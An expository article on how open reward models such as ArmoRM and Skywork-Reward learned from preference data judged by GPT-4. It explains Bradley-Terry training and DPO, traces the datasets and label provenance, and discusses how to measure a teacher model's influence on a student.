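# How open reward models depend on preference data judged by GPT-4

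## Preference labels, reward models and relabeling

A reward model is a neural network, usually adapted from an existing language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating the response. Developers use these ratings to train other language models to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Several research groups have released reward models that anyone can download, including ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward, and many openly trained chat models learned part of their behavior from such scores. These reward models learned what counts as a good response from examples, and GPT-4, a proprietary OpenAI model, judged the responses in much of that training data.

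### Pairs and judges

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred ("chosen") and the other as not ("rejected"). The judge that chooses between them can be a paid annotator, a large model such as GPT-4, or a reward model. Suppose the prompt asks why bread goes stale. One response explains that the starch recrystallizes as the loaf ages, and the other attributes it to evaporation alone. If the judge marks the starch answer as chosen, that produces one training example.

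The "chosen" response in a preference pair only has to be better than the one it is compared with, and both may be wrong, as Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers collect comparisons anyway because telling a good answer from a bad one takes less skill than writing a good one, and raters who struggle to give a response an absolute score can often still say which of two they prefer.

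Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgment from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Teams usually buy human labels from specialist vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A small contract costs around $500,000, and buyers should expect to discard much of the early batches. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

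People who train open models have had strong reasons to use a large model as the judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. When people compared summaries from policies trained on each kind of label, they preferred each policy 50% of the time. Both the judge and the policies were Google models, and the tasks were narrow, so the result may not hold for GPT-4 and general chat. Researchers still use large models as judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used one to score each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and cited lower annotation cost as one reason.

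The drawbacks of using AI labels are harder to quantify than the savings. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as high-noise and low-bias, and AI preference data as low-noise and high-bias. Human annotators disagree with one another, but much of that disagreement averages out over a large dataset. A single model judging every pair is far more consistent, so any bias it has will recur across the dataset.

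### From pairs to scores

To build a reward model, developers take a base model (a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model) and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score, $r$. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons in the 1950s:

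$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the reward model gives response $a$ a score of 2.0 and response $b$ a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that the judge prefers $a$ is about 0.82.

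Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the judge chose $a$, the loss in the example is $-\ln 0.82$, or about 0.20, and training changes the scores only slightly. If the judge chose $b$, the loss is $-\ln 0.18$, or about 1.70, and training strongly raises $b$'s score relative to $a$'s.

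This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the loss does not make scores comparable across prompts.

The loss also depends only on the judge's choices and has no term for quality. If a judge prefers one kind of response over another in 80 of 100 otherwise similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores the first kind $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39 points, above the second. This holds whether the judge favored that kind for being accurate or for being long. In the textbook derivation, a hidden "true" reward generates the preferences, and this reward is usually assumed to belong to people. When GPT-4 supplies the labels, the hidden reward is whatever GPT-4 applied under the instructions in its prompt. Lee and colleagues observe that training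 a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. GPT-4 is the teacher when it supplies the labels.

### How a policy learns from pairs

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. It has usually already been trained to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers can train the policy on preference pairs directly, or train a reward model on the pairs and use it to train the policy.

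With a reward model, the developers use reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm (often one called PPO, for proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy toward the responses that scored well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

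where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a response from the policy $\pi$. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy would drift toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. This setup is demanding. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, point out that PPO needs the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a further network that estimates future reward in memory together, which is a lot for a small open project.

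Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that everything sums to one. With the scores from the earlier example and $\beta = 1$, the odds of $a$ over $b$ rise by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5. Since rewards determine the best policy, one can also run the equation backwards and read the reward off the policy:

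$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, so it cancels. What remains is the same loss as before, with the policy's own log-probability ratio standing in for the score:

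$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is largest where the policy's implied ranking contradicts the label. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy does not generate responses during training.

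DPO on pairs that GPT-4 judged therefore trains the policy directly on GPT-4's choices. A separate reward model is still useful because it can rank responses that neither a person nor GPT-4 has assessed. *DDO-RM* (2026) gives the standard view that a reward model's score is noisy but reusable across newly generated candidates. Many open projects combine the two methods, using a reward model to make the pairs and DPO to train on them.

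### Where the pairs come from

A static dataset is a set of preference pairs that someone collected once, with responses from other models, and that others reuse unchanged. The best-known early model trained on one is Zephyr, a chat model that Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built at Hugging Face from Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from various models and GPT-4's ratings of all four. For every prompt, they made the response with the highest average rating the chosen one. They picked the rejected one at random from the other three, rather than always using the lowest-rated, because they wanted more variety and a harder learning problem. Then they ran DPO. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors, and no human annotator took part.

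Others could now do the same without paying for labels. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) used the same GPT-4-scored pairs to study how $\beta$ affects DPO. They started from one Mistral-based model, which scored 7.6 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following. Changing only $\beta$ gave scores between 12.4 and 16.3 after DPO, so identical labels can evidently produce rather different policies.

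With a static dataset, the policy learns from mistakes it may never make. The pairs may compare answers from other models and include none of the policy's own typical errors. Dong and colleagues argue that no finite dataset covers the space of prompts and responses, and that coverage worsens as training moves the policy away from where it started. Lambert adds from practice that models differ in their writing patterns, so pairs generated by the model in training, or a closely related one, tend to work better.

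On-policy relabeling is the response to that problem. The policy supplies both sides of every pair, and a reward model or another judge labels them. In the recipe of Dong and colleagues, one round goes like this:

1. Sample $n$ responses to each prompt from the current policy, half of them at a higher temperature (a setting that makes the output more random) and half at a lower one.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
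3. Make the highest-scoring response the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, and drop the pair if the two are the same.
4. Run DPO on these pairs together with those from earlier rounds, keeping the original fine-tuned model as the reference.
5. Start again with the updated policy.

They ran three rounds, each with 20,000 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, which produced 960,000 responses for at most 60,000 new pairs. A reward model only has to score each response once, but people comparing responses in pairs would need at least 22 comparisons to find the best and worst of 16, or about 1.3 million over all the prompts. At a dollar each, those comparisons would cost more than a million dollars, which is why no open project hires people for this step.

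Researchers have used both ArmoRM and a Skywork reward model to label preference data. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduces a variant of DPO, ranked generated responses with ArmoRM and reported significantly better results than with a weaker reward model. *BEACON* (2025) drew 16 responses per prompt from Alibaba's open chat model Qwen2.5-7B-instruct and used a Skywork reward model to pick the best and worst for DPO.

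Relabeling only partly removes the mismatch. The reward model was also trained on a fixed set of pairs, and as the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones in that set. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Dong and colleagues still see a reason to expect gains, because they conjecture that a reward model, which only has to distinguish good responses from bad, generalizes better to unfamiliar text than a policy, which has to write them. Their policy trained with relabeling scored higher than the one trained on static pairs, but the higher score doesn't show which judge's preferences the policy learned.

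In this loop, the policy writes the responses and a reward model ranks them. The reward model can run on the project's own machines, so nobody needs to call GPT-4. But the reward model was trained on earlier preference labels. Dong and colleagues present theirs as a stand-in for human feedback, and one of the two training mixtures they describe combines UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings with comparisons made by people. A policy trained with such a reward model may therefore learn GPT-4's preferences as well as people's.

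## Who judged the data behind ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward

ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward both trained on public datasets that their developers listed, so readers can trace most of the labels to the judge that produced them. ArmoRM trained directly on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, while Skywork-Reward received GPT-4's judgments indirectly, by training mostly on pairs that ArmoRM had labeled.

### How GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback

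Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets for *ULTRAFEEDBACK*. They took 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models, and 10,000 each from two synthetic datasets, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. The rest came from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks, and two sets of questions that test whether a model repeats falsehoods or accepts false premises.

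Four models answered each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard down to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that a family's writing style would sometimes accompany a good answer and sometimes a bad one. Because GPT-4 also judged the answers, it would have rated one of its own alongside three others for about one prompt in four.

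GPT-4 rated the responses in two ways. In the first, it read a prompt and all four responses, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The request defined each score, and GPT-4 had to justify its scores. Showing it all four responses at once was meant to keep its scoring consistent across requests. In the second, GPT-4 read one response at a time, wrote a critique of it as a tutor would, and gave it an overall score.

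The two kinds of rating can lead to different labels. Cui and colleagues trained a version of their reward model, UltraRM, on each kind and tested both versions on four sets of human comparisons. The two performed about equally on three of the sets. On WebGPT, the only set whose data had not gone into UltraRM's training, the version trained on averaged aspect scores agreed with people on 65.2% of pairs, and the version trained on overall scores agreed on 62.0%. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 applied less consistent standards when it saw responses one at a time. A gap of three points on one test is weak evidence, but anyone who turns UltraFeedback into pairs has to choose one kind of rating.

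Four responses to a prompt make six possible pairs, so the dataset could yield about 384,000. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, as do Dong and colleagues, who explain that they included every pair except those with equal scores. This implies that about one pair in nine was a tie. Zephyr's developers took a single pair per prompt and so trained on about 64,000. Converting scores to pairs also discards the size of the difference between them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), who introduced ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that scores of 1 and 5 produce the same label as scores of 2 and 3.

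To check GPT-4's judgments, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from benchmarks. The students could declare a tie, so a random guess would match another judge's verdict a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict on 68.6% of pairs. No student did as well against the other three judges, but GPT-4 still differed from the majority on almost a third of the pairs.

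GPT-4's clearest errors were in reasoning. On the benchmarks' coding, math and logic questions, it declared fewer ties than the students did and counted more losses for the UltraFeedback-trained model. The researchers then asked an expert to work out the correct answers, and the results were close to the students' verdicts, so GPT-4 had underrated the model. This test gives no error rate for the UltraFeedback ratings because it covered only benchmark answers, but GPT-4 also produced those ratings.

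### ArmoRM's three stages

Wang and colleagues designed ArmoRM to make a reward model's scores easier to inspect. It first predicts 19 separate ratings, such as correctness, verbosity and safety, and then combines them into one score. Its developers built it in three stages, each with its own training data.

Dong and colleagues did the first stage in a separate project, training Llama-3 8B as a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM took its backbone, the network that reads the text, from that model. Dong and colleagues had tried two data mixtures, and test results show that the backbone came from the larger one, which combines ten datasets. Wang and colleagues report that the backbone model scored 99.4, 65.1, 87.8 and 86.4 in four categories of RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Dong and colleagues report exactly those figures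 for the model trained on their larger mixture.

In the second stage, the developers froze the backbone and fitted a linear layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into 19 ratings:

$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W^{\top} f(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $f(x,y)$ is the list of numbers the backbone computes for prompt $x$ and response $y$, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the judges' ratings, and $W$ holds the weights to fit. The developers rescaled all ratings to a 0-to-1 scale. Most examples have only a few of the 19 ratings, and the calculation skips the missing ones. The fit was an ordinary linear regression, small enough to run on a CPU.

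In the third stage they trained a small "gating" network. It reads the prompt and decides how much each rating should count:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y), \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x) = 1$$

The gating network sets the weights $g_i$ for each prompt, and $r'_i$ is the $i$-th predicted rating after a correction for verbosity. Suppose it gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness a weight of 0.4 for some math prompt. A response with corrected ratings of 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for helpfulness then scores 0.68. The gating network was trained on preference pairs, again with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the rest of the model stayed frozen.

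The table lists the data for all three stages. Dong and colleagues name the judges for the datasets in the first column of figures. Wang and colleagues confirm two of them, GPT-4 for UltraFeedback and 200 annotators in the United States for HelpSteer.

| Dataset | Judge | Backbone (pairs) | Regression (rated examples) | Gating (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 240,000 | 340,000 |
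| UltraInteract | GPT-4 | 161,927 | – | – |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 50,156 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Capybara | GPT-4 | 14,811 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| OpenOrca | GPT-4 | 6,926 | 13,000 | – |
| Argilla-Math | GPT-4 | 2,418 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Prometheus | Not named; counted as a model | – | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 115,396 | – | 157,000 |
| SHP | People (Reddit votes) | 93,301 | – | 93,000 |
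| HelpSteer | People | 37,131 | 35,000 | 37,000 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF / BeaverTails | People | 26,874 | 30,000 | about 27,000 |
| PRM-Phase-2 | Not named; counted as people | – | – | 80,000 |
| **Total** | | 848,965 | about 585,000 | about 1,001,000 |
| **Share judged by models** | | 68% | 89% | 61% |

The largest uncertainty is who judged the Prometheus data, which supplies a third of the regression examples and a fifth of the gating pairs. Neither paper names the judge. The Prometheus project trains language models to evaluate other models, so the judge was probably a model. If people supplied the labels instead, the model-judged share would fall to 55% in the regression stage and 41% in the gating stage.

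The backbone mixture is usually called "700K", although the rows in Dong and colleagues' table add up to almost 849,000 pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as about 700,000 pairs from eight sources, leaving out CodeUltraFeedback and Argilla-Math. The rows for those eight sources add up to about 796,000. Dong and colleagues say they filtered out roughly 10% of the data, including comparisons with small score gaps, which they considered noisy. If their table shows counts from before the filtering, about 717,000 pairs from the eight sources would remain. The UltraFeedback row supports this reading, since it matches the original dataset's pair count exactly.

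Liu and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the mixture's annotations, which matches the table. That majority depends on UltraInteract, because without its labels GPT models account for 49% of the mixture's pairs. UltraInteract is a reasoning dataset in which each pair sets a correct step or solution against an incorrect one, and Dong and colleagues list GPT-4 as its annotator. But labels that mark the correct solution as better express a different kind of preference from helpfulness ratings, and most competent judges would give the same labels.

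The 89% in the regression column needs a similar caution. With the backbone frozen, each of the 19 ratings has its own weights in $W$, and only examples with that rating affect them. The 200,000 Prometheus examples therefore shape only the Prometheus rating. Human labels alone determined the weights for six of the 19 ratings: the five from HelpSteer and the safety rating from BeaverTails. UltraFeedback supplied another five ratings.

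Wang and colleagues deliberately kept similar ratings separate. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include helpfulness ratings, but from different judges following different instructions, so ArmoRM predicts one helpfulness rating learned from people and another learned from GPT-4. Anyone who runs the model can see how much weight the gating network gives each of them for a particular prompt. This shows unusually directly where a score comes from, but both ratings rely on the same backbone, which had already learned from GPT-4's choices.

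UltraFeedback is the largest dataset in each of the three stages. It makes up 40% of the backbone's pairs, 41% of the regression examples and 34% of the gating pairs. ArmoRM's developers also used it as the reference data for the verbosity correction.

### Magpie: pairs that ArmoRM labeled

Within months of its release, ArmoRM was itself a source of labels. In *MAGPIE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) wanted to make training data without paying people, writing seed questions or calling a commercial model such as GPT-4. They gave Llama-3-Instruct models only the marker text that normally comes before a user's message. These models continue whatever text they receive, so each generated a plausible user message. The researchers then gave that message to the same model and collected its answer.

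They made preference pairs much as in the relabeling loop described earlier. They selected a small set of high-quality prompts covering a range of tasks, sampled five responses to each from the model that wrote the prompt, and used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst. This produced 100,000 pairs from Llama 3 8B Instruct (the "Air" set) and 100,000 from Llama 3 70B Instruct (the "Pro" set). Two later sets used the 70B and 405B Llama 3.1 models, and according to Liu and colleagues, ArmoRM picked those pairs too.

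As in that loop, GPT-4's preferences could enter only through the reward model. Besides applying labels, ArmoRM chose which two of five responses would form the pair, so the three it ranked in the middle never reached a training set.

### What Skywork-Reward trained on

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI set out to show that a small, carefully filtered dataset could train better reward models than the large mixtures then in use. They trained two reward models, one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one from Gemma 2 27B, Google's open chat model. The 81,973 training pairs came from seven public sources.

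| Source | Pairs | Share | Who wrote the responses | Judge, as listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | 36.2% | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | 33.9% | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People and six language models | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | Eight language models | People |
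| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | 2.5% | Llama 3 70B Instruct | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air | 42 | 0.1% | Llama 3 8B Instruct | ArmoRM |

UltraFeedback is not among these sources. It appears in the Skywork paper only as part of the 700K mixture, on which Liu and colleagues trained the same two base models for comparison. Based on the listed judges, ArmoRM labeled 59,539 pairs (73%), GPT-4 labeled 8,504 (10%) and people labeled 13,930 (17%).

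ArmoRM's scores also determined which Magpie pairs stayed in. The team kept about one in six of the roughly 344,000 pairs in the four Magpie sets. They scored each pair by averaging ArmoRM's scores for its two responses, then kept the top 30% of the math pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. As a result, almost half of the remaining Magpie pairs (29,657) are about math, and another 8,193 are about coding.

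ArmoRM often scored responses from the 8B model higher than those from the 70B models. The team took this for a rating bias and subtracted 0.1 from every Air score and 0.05 from every Llama 3 Pro score, so that the ranking matched their view of which models were stronger. They did not test other offsets. The adjustment is the main reason so few pairs from the older Llama 3 models remain.

OffsetBias, GPT-4's direct contribution, is designed to counter faults in other preference data, including the tendency to treat longer answers as better. Its rejected responses look polished but contain specific, deliberate errors. GPT-4's labels in these pairs mostly confirm which response has the planted error, so they reveal less about its preferences than the UltraFeedback ratings do.

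The human share is less certain than it appears in the table. For HelpSteer2, people rated each response on five attributes, and the team kept only pairs in which the chosen response had the higher helpfulness rating. WildGuardMix is a safety dataset that tags each prompt as harmful or benign and each response as a refusal or an answer. Liu and colleagues turned these tags into pairs by preferring the refusal for a harmful prompt and the answer for a benign one. Nobody compared the two responses, so "human" could at most describe whoever assigned the tags. Many of the prompts are synthetic and language models wrote the responses, and a model may well have assigned the tags too. In that case, only HelpSteer2, about 9% of the data, has labels from people.

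An early version of Skywork's own reward model also filtered the WildGuardMix pairs. The team trained this version on the other datasets, in which ArmoRM's labels were a large majority. They then kept only the adversarial safety pairs that it already ranked correctly, because adding the rest hurt general performance. Pairs that contradicted the early version therefore could not correct it, whoever had tagged them.

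The released dataset exists in two versions. After learning that some Magpie Ultra prompts overlapped with RewardBench's, the team removed about 5,000 pairs, leaving 77,000. The removed pairs all had ArmoRM labels, so the share labeled by ArmoRM dropped slightly, to about 71%. The team also inspected the first version by hand and filtered it with several language models. Reward models trained on 66,000 of its pairs scored higher on RewardBench than those trained on all of them, but the team did not release these models and said the gain might be due to overfitting.

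Liu and colleagues list four projects that had adopted the dataset by late 2024, led by Lou, Winata, Yang and Zhang. Yang's group added a penalty on the network's internal activations to help reward models generalize. Zhang's group represented preferences through similarity between responses in a model's internal space, and the groups of Lou and Winata worked on new loss functions. A reward model trained on the full dataset gets about seven in ten of its labels from ArmoRM, whatever its architecture or loss function.

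### Counting the indirect share

How much of Skywork-Reward's data goes back to GPT-4? The strictest count includes only the pairs that GPT-4 labeled itself, which gives 10%. The loosest also includes every pair labeled by ArmoRM, on the grounds that ArmoRM learned partly from GPT-4, and gives 83%. A middle figure discounts ArmoRM's labels by the share of its own training data that models judged:

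$$\text{indirect share} = 0.104 + 0.726 \times m$$

The first number is GPT-4's direct share of the pairs, the second is ArmoRM's share, and $m$ is the model-judged share of ArmoRM's training data. Each of ArmoRM's stages gives a different value of $m$:

| Stage used for $m$ | $m$ | Indirect share |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | 0.61 | 54% |
| Backbone | 0.68 | 60% |
| Regression | 0.89 | 75% |

The range of 54% to 75% depends on who judged the doubtful entries above. If people judged the Prometheus data, the gating and regression figures fall to about 40% and 50%. If a model tagged WildGuardMix, they rise to about 63% and 83%. "Model-judged" also includes the GPT-3.5 labels in CodeUltraFeedback, so the share for GPT-4 alone is slightly lower.

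These percentages count labels and don't measure how much Skywork-Reward's scores would change if another judge had supplied the labels in place of GPT-4. One reason is that the formula assumes ArmoRM passes on its training data in fixed proportions. ArmoRM is a single function fitted to all its training data, and each of its labels is that function's output for two particular responses, so an individual label can't be described as 61% GPT-4's.

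Models judged 68% of the backbone mixture counted by pairs, but 52% counted by prompts. UltraFeedback makes up 40% of the mixture by pairs but only 19% by prompts, because each of its prompts produces more than five pairs, while a typical HH-RLHF prompt produces one. Five or six pairs built from the same four responses largely repeat the same ratings, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated comparisons.

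For some pairs, the choice of judge makes no difference. Suppose Llama 3.1 70B answers an arithmetic question five times and gets it wrong once. If ArmoRM ranks the wrong answer last, it gives the same label that GPT-4 or a math teacher would have given, so replacing GPT-4 as a judge of ArmoRM's training data would not change this pair's label. Since almost half of the Magpie pairs are about math, there may be many such pairs. But if all five answers are correct, the label depends on style, length or level of detail, and a different judge could well have chosen differently.

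ArmoRM's choices differ from those of GPT-4 models. In RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers math and code, Wang and colleagues report that ArmoRM picked the better response 97.3% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 86.9%, so the two must disagree on at least a tenth of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo is a later model than the one that rated UltraFeedback and was given different instructions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, ArmoRM does not reproduce GPT-4's judgments on reasoning, where much of Skywork-Reward's data lies.

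Counting who labeled the remaining pairs could also understate GPT-4's influence, because it leaves out how those pairs were selected. ArmoRM's scores determined which Magpie pairs were kept, and a reward model trained largely on its labels determined which safety pairs were kept. To measure the influence, someone would have to replace GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback with another judge's and repeat each step from ArmoRM's backbone to Skywork-Reward.

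## What it means for a reward model to depend on GPT-4

Saying that ArmoRM depends on GPT-4 could mean that GPT-4 supplied the model's training labels, that other labels would have produced a different model, or that the finished model ranks responses the way GPT-4 does. Each claim needs different evidence.

### Provenance, influence and agreement

Provenance is the record of which judge produced each training label. Anyone can establish it by reading the dataset documentation and counting the labels from each judge, and it does not depend on how the finished model behaves.

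Influence is how much a reward model's scores would change if another judge's labels replaced the teacher's. To measure it, developers would train the reward model twice on the same pairs, once with GPT-4's labels and once with the other judge's. They would then compare the two resulting models, $r_T$ and $r_J$, on new pairs of responses $a$ and $b$. A simple measure is the share of new pairs that the two models rank in opposite orders:

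$$I = P\big[\,(r_T(a)-r_T(b))\,(r_J(a)-r_J(b)) < 0\,\big]$$

Two models trained on identical labels from different random starting points will also disagree on some pairs, so developers should subtract that rate of disagreement. The result depends on the replacement judge too. Replacing GPT-4 with a similar chat model might change few rankings, while replacing it with practicing nurses could change many rankings on medical questions.

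Influence functions offer a cheaper estimate. They approximate, without retraining, how the loss on a set of trusted test pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

$$\text{effect of pair } i \;\approx\; -\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The gradients $\nabla$ measure how the test loss $L_{\text{test}}$ and pair $i$'s loss $\ell_i$ respond to small changes in the model's parameters $\theta$. $H$ measures how sharply the training loss curves around the final parameters. A positive result means the pair makes the model worse on the test pairs. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applied the method to reward models to detect labeler biases in preference data. The approximation holds for small changes to the training data, but replacing all 340,000 UltraFeedback labels would be a large change.

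Agreement is how often two judges prefer the same response, whatever the cause. It is the easiest of the three to measure. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) measured it by sampling 1,000 pairs that a reward model had labeled, asking a GPT-4 model to choose the better response in each, and counting the matches.

Agreement is also easy to misread, because two judges who are usually right will usually agree. If one judge is right with probability $p$, the other with probability $q$, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

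$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Two judges who are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on 82% of pairs. When they disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check existing datasets and found that it often contradicted both GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and the averaged human scores in HelpSteer.

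### Cases that pull them apart

A reward model can agree with GPT-4 without having learned from any GPT-4 labels. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses. They discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or showed no overall preference, which left about 6,800 for training. They used these pairs, along with human helpfulness ratings, to turn Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into a reward model. In RewardBench's Chat category, it picked the better response in 97.5% of pairs, and GPT-4o in 96.1%. Their mistakes cover at most 6.4% of the pairs, so the two must agree on at least 93.6%.

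The likely reason is that these pairs are easy. Each has one good answer and one bad one, and the base model scored 97.2% on them as a judge before any of this training. In the Chat-Hard category, which compares good answers with great ones, the two scored 85.7% and 76.1%. With those scores, they could agree on as few as 61.8% of pairs.

GPT-4 can also supply a label without influencing the outcome, as when it marks a wrong arithmetic answer the same way any careful person would. It can have more influence where reasonable judges differ. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts responses that violate an explicit instruction, which get consistent feedback, with a pair in which one response offers practical help and the other empathy. Both responses in that pair are appropriate, so the label depends much more on who is judging.

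Skywork-Reward's safety pairs got their labels from a rule that prefers refusals of harmful prompts. The labels therefore reflect the judgment of whoever wrote the rule and whoever tagged the prompts as harmful. GPT-4 would probably agree with most of the labels, but its judgment helped produce them only if it tagged the prompts.

Labeling rules have biases too. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) labeled pairs of responses by combining simple rules, then examined cases where the new labels differed from existing ones. When the question was when Nebraska joined the union, the rules favored a response that asked "What year?" over one that gave the correct year, 1867. In another pair, they favored a longer, more detailed response over the concise one that the annotator had preferred. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to favor length even if GPT-4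 labels played no part in its training.

Influence can also exist where the label record doesn't mention GPT-4, as it may in the Skywork-Reward pairs that ArmoRM labeled.

### How a student can outscore its teacher

Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 83.3 for GPT-4o used as judges. They suggested that it could replace GPT-4 in many annotation jobs at lower cost. The scores also suggest that ArmoRM does more than relay GPT-4's judgments, because a model that only relayed them should not be able to judge better than GPT-4.

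A reward model can pick the better answer more often than GPT-4 does, even if it trained only on GPT-4's judgments. Suppose it trains on many pairs in which one answer overlooks part of the question. GPT-4 picks the better answer 75% of the time, and its errors follow no pattern that the reward model can detect. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the better kind of answer scores $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.10 points, above the worse kind. That gap corresponds to a 75% probability that GPT-4 prefers the better answer, but choosing the higher-scoring answer in such pairs gives the better one every time.

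The same process can make the reward model less accurate than GPT-4 when GPT-4 has a bias. Suppose GPT-4 picks the longer answer in 70% of the pairs where that answer is worse. The reward model learns to score the longer answer about 0.85 points higher, so it picks the worse answer in all of these pairs, whereas GPT-4 picked the better one in 30% of them.

In practice, the student trains on a limited number of similar pairs, and by chance the teacher's errors may outnumber its correct labels among them. The table shows how often a student that follows the majority label would pick each answer.

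| Similar pairs in training | Picks the better answer (teacher does so 75% of the time) | Picks the longer, worse answer (teacher does so 70% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% |
| 11 | 97% | 92% |
| 21 | 99% | 97% |

More data makes the student better on the first kind of pair and worse on the second. On a test with 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, the teacher scores $0.8 \times 75 + 0.2 \times 30 = 66\%$, and a student with plenty of data scores 80%. The student scores higher as long as the second kind makes up less than about 45% of the test. So a student can outscore its teacher overall and still have a worse version of the teacher's bias.

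This student model agrees with its teacher on only 74% of the pairs, although the teacher supplied every label. The teacher can still have a large influence on the student despite this moderate agreement.

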